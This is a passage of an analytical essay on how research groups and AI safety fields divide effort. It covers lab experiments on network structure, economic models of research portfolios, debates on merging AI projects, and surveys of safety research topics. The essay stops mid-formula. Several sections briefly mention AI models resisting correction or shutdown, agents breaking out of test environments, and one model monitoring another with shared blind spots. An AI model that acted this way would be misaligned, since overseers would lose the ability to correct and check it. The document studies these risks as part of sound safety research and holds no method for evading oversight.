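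In half the groups, everyone saw all the other members' remedies after every trial. The other groups were split into three pairs whose partners saw each other's remedies. From the 36th trial, people occasionally moved between pairs and brought what they knew. Seven of the 12 groups split into pairs made both key discoveries, and none of the 12 groups that shared all their remedies did. If the two arrangements were equally good, a gap this large would appear in only about one in 200 experiments.

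The fully connected groups led early on, but on average they produced their best remedy after only 35 trials. Players usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. Once the whole group was partway along path A, the first steps of path B scored worse than the remedies everyone already had, so nobody took them.

However, separation did not always produce variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to choose the same path. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths but compared notes too early, and the pairs that were behind switched to the more rewarding one.

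In *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020), Brackbill and Centola tested something closer to real research. They recruited people online for data science competitions to build better statistical models. In each of eight trials, one group had a network that spread solutions quickly and another had one that spread them slowly. The group with the slower network did better in all eight, which would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. But the rules made copying especially dangerous, because participants could improve their own model only in small steps, could adopt anyone else's model whole, and could never move to a worse one.

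### Breaks between rounds of sharing

Groups can also share everything, but only occasionally. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked people in groups of three to find the shortest route through 25 cities. Each person made 17 attempts. In some groups, members saw each other's routes after every attempt, in others only after every third attempt, and in the rest never.

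| Contact between members | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 |

The difference between intermittent contact and none could easily be due to chance. But the groups without contact found worse routes on average, because members who were doing badly had nobody to learn from. Groups with intermittent contact matched the average route of groups in constant contact and the best route of groups with none.

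People improved most in the rounds when they saw each other's routes after a period apart. Even the person with the best route improved, although there was no better route to copy. The others' routes were longer overall but contained correct stretches that the best one lacked. When people were in constant contact, their routes were already too similar for this to help much.

Bernstein and colleagues then repeated the experiment but let people reload their own best route with a single click. The advantage of intermittent contact disappeared, with success rates of 39.1% for constant contact, 39.3% for intermittent contact and 38.1% for none. People tried 20% to 30% fewer different routes, since they could more easily return to their best one so far. A break from other people's ideas seems to help only if people use it to try something new.

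### Why the results differ

Recent overviews disagree about whether experiments show that groups search better when they share less. Zollman's survey lists Mason and Watts among the experiments in which limiting information can help, but Mason and Watts found the reverse. Akçakır and colleagues write that most earlier experiments favour fast communication, but two of the three they cite were about coordination, such as choosing colours so that no two neighbours match. People doing such tasks benefit from knowing what others are doing. Looking at the features of each search task is more informative than counting results.

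| Experiment | Could people reach a very different solution? | Which groups did better |
|---|---|---|
| Mason, Jones and Goldstone | Yes, by guessing a distant number | Well-connected groups on easy problems, clustered groups on hard ones |
| Mason and Watts | Yes, by choosing any point on the map | Groups with faster networks |
| Derex and Boyd | Only by giving up a better remedy for a while | Partly connected groups |
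| Brackbill and Centola | Only by copying someone | Groups with slower networks |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Yes, by drawing a new route | Groups with intermittent contact, unless people could store routes |

Derex and Boyd use the first of these differences to explain why their result contradicts Mason and Watts's. A group stuck on a low peak of the map could escape with one lucky guess, but a group stuck in the remedy task could not, because the best remedies needed ingredients it had not yet unlocked. Derex and Boyd argue that real technology is more like the remedy task, since most inventions depend on earlier ones. That is plausible, but they also designed the task to require combining two paths. They showed that full connection is harmful when a problem has this structure, but not how many real problems have it.

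People also differ in what they copy. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) simulated groups of 100 on the 15-choice landscape. When agents copied the best solution among a few others, slow networks did better in the long run, as Lazer and Friedman had found. When agents copied the most common solution among those few, fast networks did better. In both cases agents switched only if the new solution was better than their own, so copying the most common solution was more careful here than simply following the crowd.

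Copying the most common solution worked better on complex problems because a new best solution did not immediately attract everyone. Barkoczi and Galesic point to signs that Mason and Watts's participants copied this way. The participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution when two or three of their contacts had it, and those in faster networks explored more than those in slower ones. If so, they avoided the rush to a single solution that slow networks are supposed to prevent. In simulations by the philosopher Jingyi Wu, groups also kept more variety when members adopted any solution better than their own instead of always adopting the best, provided they didn't look at each other's work too often.

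Group members can also share advice. In Akçakır and colleagues' simulation, each agent had a skill that let it see some possible improvements that others missed. Agents who collaborated asked their neighbours which steps they would take from the asker's current position, but could still pursue their own solution. Fully connected groups did better than groups arranged in a line when agents mostly collaborated, but worse when they mostly copied. Groups got the benefits of both strategies by collaborating first and copying at the end, when they had run out of improvements and the remaining agents only needed to catch up.

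Short experiments tend to favour full connection, because slow networks start behind in the simulations, as the partly connected groups did in the remedy task. But short experiments also leave out some drawbacks of too much separation. Small isolated groups invent less and can lose skills when people leave. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) included such effects in a simulation in *Divide and conquer* and found that an intermediate amount of separation produced the most progress.

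### Do findings from tight-knit fields hold up?

Groups in laboratory experiments search for minutes or hours, while scientists work on the same question for years. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, looked for a similar effect in biomedical research. They took published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene, and compared them with results from a large programme of automated experiments. A claim counted as replicated if the automated experiments found an effect in the same direction.

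The full sample contained 51,292 claims from 3,363 papers. Claims that appeared in a single paper replicated 19% more often than chance would predict, while those that appeared in several papers replicated about 45% more often, with a wide uncertainty range of 22% to 74%. Agreement between papers is therefore some evidence that a claim is true.

Danchev and colleagues examined 2,493 claims with at least two published findings each. Some claims came from centralised communities, in which the same authors appeared on many of the papers and used similar methods. Others came from separate teams with more varied methods. The claims from centralised communities were less likely to replicate. Five papers that share authors and methods can all repeat one mistake, so they provide less evidence than five independent ones.

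This does not prove that centralisation caused the failures. Danchev and colleagues could not assign scientists to communities at random, and tight-knit communities may study different drugs or take on harder questions. A claim may also be correct under the original conditions and still fail in the automated experiments, because a drug can affect a gene in one type of cell and not in another. If centralised communities tend to work under narrower conditions, their claims would fail more often even when they were correct.

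The study measures overlap in people and methods. It provides little evidence about openness, since all the findings were published. It is therefore more relevant to a joint research programme in which AI developers share staff and techniques than to companies that publish their results but work separately. The study also supports having rivals check each other's models with their own tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, because rerunning the first company's test would repeat any flaw in it.

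### What this means for sharing safety results in rounds

AI companies could copy the intermittent arrangement by working on safety methods separately for some months and then publishing their results on an agreed date. OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models came close to one such round. The groups in the experiments had between three and 16 people, which is close to the number of frontier developers, though each developer has many teams.

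In the route-finding experiment, even the leaders improved after seeing the others' weaker solutions. The same should apply to safety methods whose parts can be separated, so even the company with the best methods has a reason to take part in a round of sharing. It might reject a rival's overall approach to monitoring but still borrow the rival's way of detecting when a model recognises a test.

However, companies resemble the people who could reload their best route, because they keep their code, trained models and records. A team with a working method is also under pressure to refine it. If companies spend the months between rounds improving what they already have, the experiment with stored routes suggests that sharing in rounds will work no better than sharing continuously. Companies that share on a schedule would also need to reserve some effort for new approaches.

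Working separately may also fail to produce variety, because developers that favour the same cheap methods could easily end up like the three pairs that all chose one path. Agreeing that each company will start with a different approach would address this directly. Keeping results private would help only if the companies were already inclined to differ.

AI agents could follow the intermittent pattern more closely. A developer can run several teams of agents on the same problem, keep them from seeing each other's work, and start each attempt without a record of the last one. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti and colleagues (2024) had groups of AI agents play a game of combining simple things, such as earth and water, to create new ones. Groups whose connections changed over time did better than fully connected groups, much as in the remedy task. The agents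 were far weaker than those of 2026, so the result may not hold for current agents, but repeating the study would be inexpensive.

The experiments differ from the AI industry in two ways that limit how far their results apply. Participants saw accurate scores right away, whereas a company may not learn for years that a safety method has failed, and by then a round of sharing could have spread the method to other companies. Participants also lost nothing but points while they waited. Sharing in rounds therefore makes sense for research on methods, but not for warnings. If a company discovers that its agents can break out of a test environment, its rivals need to know immediately, because waiting until the next round could expose them to the same accident.

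The search for safe AI methods also has a different aim. A group looking for a short route succeeds when one member finds it, but a single careless AI company could cause a disaster even if its rivals had excellent methods, so the worst performer matters as much as the best. In Akçakır and colleagues' simulation, agents who only collaborated found the best solutions, but some fell far behind, and copying helped those agents do better. A plan to share in rounds would therefore have to end with every company adopting methods that work, which publication alone does not guarantee.

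None of the experiments shows how many months should pass between rounds of sharing. Derex and Boyd reason that separation helps only when groups invent new things faster than inventions spread between them, so each company would need enough time to make real progress on its own approach. The right interval would be shorter as AI speeds up research, or if dangerous capabilities were close, because groups that shared less usually did worse at first.

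## How should research effort be spread, and do rival firms spread it well?

Working separately for a while produces variety only if people start with different approaches. The number of approaches a field should try depends on how likely they are to fail together and how much another team adds to an approach that others are already pursuing. Economists call the set of approaches, and the effort given to each, a research portfolio. Their models suggest that rival firms often choose too narrow a portfolio, but a joint programme can easily choose an even narrower one.

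### The arithmetic of a portfolio

Suppose researchers have three approaches to a safety problem, each with a 30% chance of working. If the approaches are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.7³, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one works is about 66%. If either all three work or all three fail, the chance is 30%, the same as if researchers tried only one.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose all three approaches rest on one assumption, which has a 60% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach works half the time, and if it is false, none of them works. Each approach still has a 30% chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is now 0.6 × (1 − 0.5³), or 52.5%. A fourth approach that rests on the same assumption would add less than 4 percentage points. One that rests on a different assumption would add about 7 points, even if its chance of working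 were only 15%.

Extra effort on one approach also has diminishing returns. Suppose approach A has a 50% chance of being sound, and any team that works on a sound approach has a 60% chance of getting it to work. One team on A succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. With two teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4²), or 42%, and with three it is about 47%. It cannot exceed 50%, the chance that A is sound. Approach B has only a 25% chance of being sound, so one team on it succeeds 15% of the time.

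If there are only two teams, both should work on A. That gives a 42% chance of success, slightly more than the 40.5% from putting one team on each. A third team should work on B. It would add about 5 points on A but almost 9 on B, which is B's 15% chance of success multiplied by the 58% chance that both teams on A fail. A very small field can therefore be right to concentrate on its best idea, while a larger one with the same information should spread out.

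Independent approaches are more valuable than these calculations imply, because the calculations treat one success as enough. AI developers layer their safety methods, so a second working method also helps if it catches failures that the first one misses.

### Trying several approaches before choosing one

A field doesn't have to fund every approach to the end. The economist Richard Nelson studied parallel development for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that the Air Force had the best reason to develop competing designs when it wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which design was best, and could build prototypes that cost little compared with the whole system. Developing designs in parallel works well if early development quickly reduces the uncertainty. Nelson also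 concluded that it sometimes makes sense to finish and test several systems before awarding the production contract.

Suppose a design costs 100 to develop fully and has a 30% chance of working, and spending the first 10 is enough to find out whether it works. Starting five independent designs costs 50. The chance that at least one works is 83%, and finishing it costs another 90. The average total is about 125, so spending a quarter more than the cost of fully developing one design raises the chance of success from 30% to 83%.

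*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) found that it is usually worth supporting more approaches when success would be more valuable and when each approach is less likely to succeed. If each approach has a 90% chance of success, adding a third raises the chance that at least one succeeds by less than 1 percentage point. If each has a 30% chance, the third adds almost 15 points. AI safety meets both conditions, since a reliable method would be extremely valuable and no existing method is close to certain to work.

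Safety research less clearly meets Nelson's condition about early tests. Researchers can try a method cheaply on a small model, but some of the failures they worry about may appear only in much more capable ones. If so, a small test can rule out methods that don't work at all but can't identify the best of the rest, and developers would have to keep several methods going for longer and at greater expense.

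### How credit for being first divides scientists

No central authority tells most scientists what to work on. If they all chose the theory the evidence favoured, nobody would work on the others. Kitcher (1990) begins *The Division of Cognitive Labor* with the phlogiston theory of burning. Almost every chemist in Europe accepted it in the 1770s, but by 1804 it had died out. Some chemists had to work on the alternative while it still looked unlikely.

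Kitcher argues that ambition can spread scientists across different approaches without a planner. A scientist who wants credit considers both how likely an approach is to succeed and how many others are already working on it. The more people there are, the less likely any one of them is to make the discovery, so a less promising approach with fewer people can offer a better chance of credit.

In the example with approaches A and B, suppose all the credit goes to one successful team, chosen at random if several succeed. Up to four teams would all choose A. A fifth team would have a 9.9% chance of winning the credit with A and a 10.0% chance with B, so it would choose B even if it cared nothing about variety.

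Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used this idea to explain the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He regards the rule as a way of dividing resources among research programmes to society's greatest benefit. It suits problems where discovering the answer a second time is worth little, such as finding the structure of DNA.

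Safety research fits that description badly. A test that shows a method works on one company's models is much more convincing after a rival has repeated it on its own models. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that Kitcher's and Strevens's defence of the priority rule depends on strong assumptions about whether published findings replicate. If many first findings are wrong, too few people will check them under a rule that gives little credit for doing so.

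The scientists in Kitcher's and Strevens's models also know roughly how promising each approach is. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists who had to find this out by exploring. They moved around a grid of 10,201 possible approaches, most of them worthless, with two hills of valuable ones. "Followers" moved towards better approaches that others had already tried, while "mavericks" avoided anything already tried. Ten mavericks found both peaks 99% of the time, while ten followers never did. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers increased the share of valuable approaches that the group explored from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a few mavericks made the followers more productive.

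That conclusion came from a programming error. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the code and found that followers moved to any previously visited approach at least as good as their own, although the published rule required a better one. A lone follower among worthless approaches therefore moved back and forth between two of them forever. With the error fixed, mavericks contributed only their own discoveries. A hundred followers explored 23% of the valuable approaches by themselves and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them.

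Alexander and colleagues also simulated scientists who all followed one rule: turn away from anyone who comes too close. Half the groups of 100 found both peaks within 37 steps, compared with 54 for mavericks. The comparison isn't exact, because these scientists also had occasional insights into where the nearest peak was. But it shows that a group can cover many approaches without a mixture of bold and cautious people, as long as its members avoid working too close to each other.

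How much any of this helps depends on the shape of the landscape, which nobody knows for a real research problem. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, built a different landscape model in which mixing explorers and followers does help under some conditions. The case for spreading people across approaches is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular mix of personalities.

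### Why rivals choose similar projects

In the example, competition for credit eventually sends a team to B, but too late. The table compares the best division of teams with the one rivals would choose.

| Teams | Best division | Chance of success | Rivals' choice | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both on A | 42% | Both on A | 42% |
| 3 | 2 on A, 1 on B | 51% | All on A | 47% |
| 4 | 3 on A, 1 on B | 55% | All on A | 49% |
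| 5 | 3 on A, 2 on B | 58% | 4 on A, 1 on B | 56% |

A third team has a 15.6% chance of winning if it works on A and 11.4% if it works on B, so it chooses A. But its work on A raises the chance that anyone succeeds by only 4.8 percentage points, so most of its expected winnings come from beating teams that would have solved the problem anyway.

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) proved a more general version of this result. In its model, two firms each choose a project, and the more similar the projects are, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together. Unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the firm that produced it receives its full social value. Even with this reward, the firms choose projects that are too similar. A firm that chooses a project less like its rival's makes it more likely that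 one of them will succeed when the other fails. Society gains whichever firm succeeds, but the firm gets nothing when its rival does.

In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, several teams should often work on the same problem, even though some will inevitably make the same discovery. Dasgupta and Maskin argue only that competition makes projects too similar on average, and they call this conclusion tentative. They also show that rivals often choose projects that are too risky, because a risky project can beat a competitor's solid result. An industry's projects can therefore be both too risky and too similar.

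When a project can only succeed or fail, their equations also show that the bias shrinks as the reward for succeeding alone grows relative to the reward for succeeding together. If a team is paid only when every other team fails, it is paid for exactly what it adds. In the example, the third team would then have a 4.8% chance of being paid if it chose A and an 8.7% chance if it chose B, so it would choose B. A funder of safety research could apply this by paying for a new monitoring method according to how many failures it catches that existing methods miss.

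In real science, runners-up still get much of the credit. Hill and Stein analyzed more than 1,600 races to publish protein structures and found that papers that came second received 21% fewer citations over five years but were only 2.6% less likely to be published (Kellogg Insight, 2025). Giving runners-up more credit reduces the temptation to rush, but it also gives researchers less reason to try something different. If every successful team in the example received full credit, however many others succeeded, all five would choose A, where each has a 30% chance of success.

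Rivals can also crowd into the same problems. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) gives an example with two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. A researcher working alone solves either problem with probability 3/8, and two working together solve it with probability 1/2. Putting both on the valuable problem yields 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 on average, and putting one on each yields the same, 3/8 × (3 + 1) = 1.5. But if the researchers will get a second chance later, splitting up is slightly better, because they can still work on the valuable problem together if it remains unsolved. Left to themselves, both choose the valuable problem, because each expects half of 1.5, or 0.75, from it and only 0.375 from working on the other.

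When there are many researchers and problems, newcomers to an area generally respond to the average reward there, but the benefit to society depends on how much one more person adds. In a rough calculation that assumed researchers couldn't move between problems, Hopenhayn and Squintani found that the best allocation could be worth up to about 20% more than the competitive one. They expect larger losses when researchers can move on to new problems. Patents don't correct this misallocation, because they give inventors rights over solutions but not over unsolved problems.

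An area also attracts too many researchers if its problems are easy, so the most crowded areas may not be the most important. In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) find that firms race towards easy, less valuable projects, and that patents and prizes may fail to prevent this. AI companies therefore probably work too much on faults that customers notice and that a team can fix within months.

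Secretive firms repeat each other's failures partly because a firm benefits when its competitors pursue an idea it already knows to be hopeless, as *The Role Of Information In Innovation And Competition* explains. An AI company has less reason to hide a dead end in safety research, because a rival's accident could hurt it too. But researchers get little credit for failed experiments, and writing them up takes time, so companies may not publish them even when they have nothing to gain from silence.

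In all these models, whoever solves the problem first wins a prize. AI companies get some credit for inventing a safety method, but they may care more about whether the method is cheap and fits their products. The models are therefore good evidence that competition doesn't guarantee variety, but not a reliable way to estimate how much variety AI companies lose because of it.

### When cooperation increases research

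Competition can also reduce the total amount of research. If rivals can use what a firm discovers, the firm pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Economists call the benefit to others a spillover.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled two firms that first do research to cut their production costs and then compete for customers. If firm 1 does an amount of research x₁ and firm 2 does x₂, firm 1's cost of making each unit falls by x₁ + βx₂. The number β measures the spillover. At 0 a firm learns nothing from its rival's research, and at 1 it benefits as much as if the research were its own.

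Firms that plan their research jointly take into account how each firm's research affects the other. One firm's research cuts the other's costs, but it also makes the first firm a stronger competitor that takes customers from the other. When β is above 0.5, the first effect is larger and cooperating firms do more research than rivals would, while below 0.5 they do less. The table applies the formulas to a case where the highest price any customer would pay is 10 above the initial unit cost, and the slope of demand multiplied by the cost parameter for research is 4.

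| Spillover (β) | Research by each rival | Research by each cooperating firm | Best amount for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 0.72 | 1.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 1.22 | 3.78 |

Firms do too little research whether they compete or cooperate on it, and the shortfall is worst when spillovers are large. Cooperation then narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Customers do best if the firms cooperate on research and still compete to sell. If firms with large spillovers also agree on how much to sell, they do even more research but sell less than firms that compete on both.

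In a correction to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) write that spillovers are larger for general research, done before anyone has a product in mind, because it is harder to keep private than work on a specific application. Spillovers also depend on the agreement between the firms, and integrated laboratories could raise β to 1. By this reasoning, the case for AI companies to pool research is strongest for general questions, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its reasoning, and weaker for work on a filter that suits only one company's product.

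The problem is probably worse for safety research than in the model. Firms in the model profit from their own research through lower costs, whereas much safety research earns a company nothing directly and protects people who aren't its customers. However, the model measures only how much research firms do, not how they divide it among methods. Two companies could double their joint spending and still put all of it into one method.

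Companies can pool some of their research and still do their own. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do both and finds that each kind makes the other more productive. With two firms, joint work makes up between 20% and 80% of their total research, and this share grows with spillovers.

### Assigning approaches or picking a winner

A joint programme for safety research would have to decide which methods to fund. Suppose it has five teams and the same two approaches, A and B. It could assign three teams to A and two to B, or put all five on A. The table compares these choices with what rivals would do. The last column shows what happens if everyone has misjudged the approaches, so that B actually has a 50% chance of being sound and A has a 25% chance.

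| Arrangement | Division of teams | Chance of success if A is better | Chance of success if B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint body that assigns approaches | 3 on A, 2 on B | 58% | 56% |
| Separate rivals | 4 on A, 1 on B | 56% | 47% |
| Joint body that picks a winner | 5 on A | 49% | 25% |

The joint body can do better than competition or much worse, depending on how it makes decisions. Spreading the teams protects the programme when the judgement is wrong and has no downside here when it is right. Such misjudgements are easy to make about safety methods, so the last column matters at least as much as the one before it.

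Rivals would do better than the table suggests if they disagreed about which approach was best, because some would then choose B because they believed in it. A joint body could lose this advantage if it made everyone accept a single ranking, but it could avoid this by letting teams propose their own approaches and stepping in only when too many choose the same one.

Assignment also has to be fair to teams given the unpopular approach. With three teams, the one assigned to B has only an 11.4% chance of winning the credit, so it would prefer to switch to A. But two teams on A and one on B together have a 50.7% chance of success. If they agreed in advance to share the credit equally, each could expect 16.9% of it, compared with 15.6% if all three worked on A. All three therefore have a reason to sign the agreement. They would also need a way to check that the team assigned to B was working on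 it.

A sensible body would classify methods by the assumptions they depend on. By Dung and Mai's ratings, human feedback and feedback from an AI model would probably fail together, so assigning one company to each would be close to putting two teams on the same approach.

The body would also have to move teams as evidence came in, as Nelson recommended for aircraft. A joint programme is most likely to settle on one method at this stage, because managers may drop a method after a few bad early tests. A rule made in advance could help, such as giving no approach more than half the budget until it has passed tests on models near the frontier.

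### One AI project or several

Some people want to go much further and merge all advanced AI development in the United States and allied countries into one project. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought tentatively oppose this. They mention variety only briefly, noting that fewer projects could mean less innovation.

Merging American AI projects could help or hurt on most of the issues they consider. A merged project would have more computing power, which might extend the American lead over China and leave more time for caution later. But it might be slow and bureaucratic, and China might respond by merging its own projects. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more government help in securing them, but it would be a more tempting target for spies.

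A merger's effect on finding mistakes is easier to predict. Competing projects employ people who understand the technology and have a reason to expose each other's failings. A merger would leave far fewer independent experts to do this. Misconduct would be less likely to be exposed, and if the merged project settled on a flawed safety method, there would be no equally capable outsider to point out the flaw.

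One reply to Hadshar and Davidson is that every additional project is another chance to build a dangerous system. If four projects each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them did so would be 34%, compared with 10% for a single project. So although variety helps in a search, where one success is enough, it is dangerous in the systems that companies actually release, because a single failure may cause a catastrophe.

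The objection is a good reason to limit how many organisations may build the most dangerous systems, and to make all of them use the best available methods. It is a much weaker reason to merge their research, because teams can test different safety methods on models they keep under tight control, and every developer can then adopt the ones that work. The objection also assumes that a merged project would be as careful as each separate one, which depends on how its managers run it and whether it is racing against China.

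Hadshar and Davidson think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects. They describe two compromises. In the first, a central project does only the first stage of training and safety testing, then lets several companies adapt and sell its models. This would reduce the project's commercial power, but every company would start from the same model and inherit any flaw that later training failed to remove. In the second, several projects continue, but each needs a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. This keeps more independent research while still letting the central body control the pace.

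A merger could also include more countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, tentatively favours an international project and includes a draft treaty to create one. Bringing rival states into the project would address the race between them, which a purely western merger might make worse. Including them would also leave fewer independent developers to try a method that the project had rejected, so the project would need to reserve part of its budget for dissenting research teams.

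## How varied is AI safety research today?

AI safety researchers publish work on dozens of approaches, but most of that work falls into a few large groups. Approaches with different names also often depend on the same training methods, testers and AI models. Counting approaches therefore overstates how many independent chances the field has of finding a safety method that works.

### Safety papers from three companies, 2022 to 2024

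Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and an online archive of research papers, and kept work on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They read the titles and abstracts, put each paper in the one category that fitted best, and used a language model to check their choices.

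| Topic | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's inner workings into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Prevent bad behaviour in unusual situations | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities | 9 |
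| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and discourage attempts to gain power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems with guarantees, such as formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Make models worse at some dangerous tasks | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create simple examples of bad behaviour to test remedies on | 1 |
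| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a model can do even if it works against its developer | 0 |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. A standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of the topics' shares, is about 0.24 here. Four equally popular topics would give 0.25, so by this measure the companies' research was about as varied as if they had divided it evenly among four of the eleven topics.

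Commercial incentives explain some of this, since training on human feedback also improves the product. Delaney and colleagues looked for topics that companies were neglecting and would probably continue to neglect, and named model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They thought research on these might progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or universities funded it.

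### The wider field in 2025 and 2026

Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2025* is a newer count that covers far more of the field. It lists papers and blog posts from the year to November 2025, by universities, nonprofits and independent researchers as well as companies. It sorts them by research agenda, meaning a set of projects with similar methods or aims. The table shows the total number of listings in each group. Some work appears under more than one agenda, so the totals include it more than once.

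| Group | Agendas | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and controlling current models' behaviour | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Interactions among several AIs, or between AIs and society | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or align AI | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 2% |

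Red-teaming has the most listings of any agenda, with 57. Sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features that people can recognise, is second with 44. Debate has only 6, AI with guaranteed safety properties has 5, and Scientist AI, a proposed system without goals of its own, has 2.

Arb lists 22 entries on controlling untrusted models, a topic on which the three companies had published nothing by mid-2024, and 12 on each of two agendas for aligning several AIs. These topics probably grew, but by less than the comparison suggests, because Arb counted everybody's work and not just the three companies'. Safety by construction is still rare even in this wider count, as Delaney and colleagues feared.

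The numbers are approximate. Arb's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and a commenter found that one entry listed three outputs under invented titles, though the links were correct.

Whether this is a good distribution depends on what the field needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, offers one list of priorities. Under risk assessment, it includes evaluating AI systems, their later effects on the world, the risk of losing control of them, and secure infrastructure for running evaluations. Under development, it includes specifying what a system should do, designing it, and verifying that it works as specified.

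Researchers study evaluation heavily and verification much less, at least in its strictest form, which is a mathematical guarantee. None of the 74 agendas in Arb's review is about secure evaluation infrastructure, but Arb deliberately left out most security work and policy research, so such work may exist outside the review.

Arb also noted which basic problems each agenda addresses. According to the review's website, 24 agendas deal with the difficulty of specifying human values, while 6 deal with the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist correction or shutdown. Six is a small number for a problem that could make every later mistake harder to fix. An even split wouldn't necessarily be better, though, since one problem may be harder or more urgent than the other.

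### What the counts leave out

Companies often keep their research private. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons: a safety technique may also make a model more capable and so help competitors, details of a defence may help attackers, and writing a paper takes time. Companies may also share their work in forms other than papers.

Published papers can give a misleading picture of which areas people work in. Arb estimates that more than 500 people work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by repeatedly adjusting its training. Most of them are on teams inside AI companies. Arb lists only 18 outputs on iterative alignment during or after the first stage of training, fewer than half as many as for sparse coding. Counting staff instead of publications would make the field look much more concentrated on the training methods that every developer already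 uses.

Private work could also include unusual approaches unknown to outsiders. Nobody outside the companies can check, so a funder who wants to support a neglected approach may pay for something a company has already tried. The easiest remedy would be for developers to publish how many people and how much computing power each approach gets, which they could do without revealing any results.

### Shared assumptions, people and testers

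Arb's website lists the assumptions behind each agenda, which helps show where approaches with different names could fail together. Inoculation prompting means asking a model for mild misbehaviour during training so that it doesn't learn to misbehave in general. Steering means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. These techniques work very differently, but their entries give the same long list of assumptions, including that capabilities will grow fairly smoothly, that models learn roughly humanlike concepts, and that a model can't easily deceive people without practice. The reviewers may have reused a standard list to save time, but sudden jumps in capability would plausibly threaten both techniques.

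People also carry ideas between organisations. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith described moving from a major funder of AI safety research to a job designing the character of Anthropic's models. Such moves spread good methods quickly, without any formal agreement. They can also spread the same opinions about what is worth trying, which may lead the funder and the company to agree more than they otherwise would. A few examples can't show how strong this effect is.

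Developers also rely on some of the same testers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A shared tester lets people compare models from different companies. But if its tests miss a type of failure, every developer can pass without knowing about the problem. Two or three testers that design their tests separately would reduce this risk at a modest cost.

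### Do different models make the same mistakes?

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that developers use AI models to speed up AI research. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), also from UK AISI, reports that it is now typical to have one frontier model monitor another. If models share blind spots, one may approve another's mistakes, and research teams that use different models may still miss the same problem.

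Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. On a question with four options, two models that chose their wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Some real pairs matched far more often. Two related models from Meta agreed on 97% of their shared errors in one dataset. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Across the data, more accurate models made more similar errors.

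Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two very good models will agree often just because both are right. It is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

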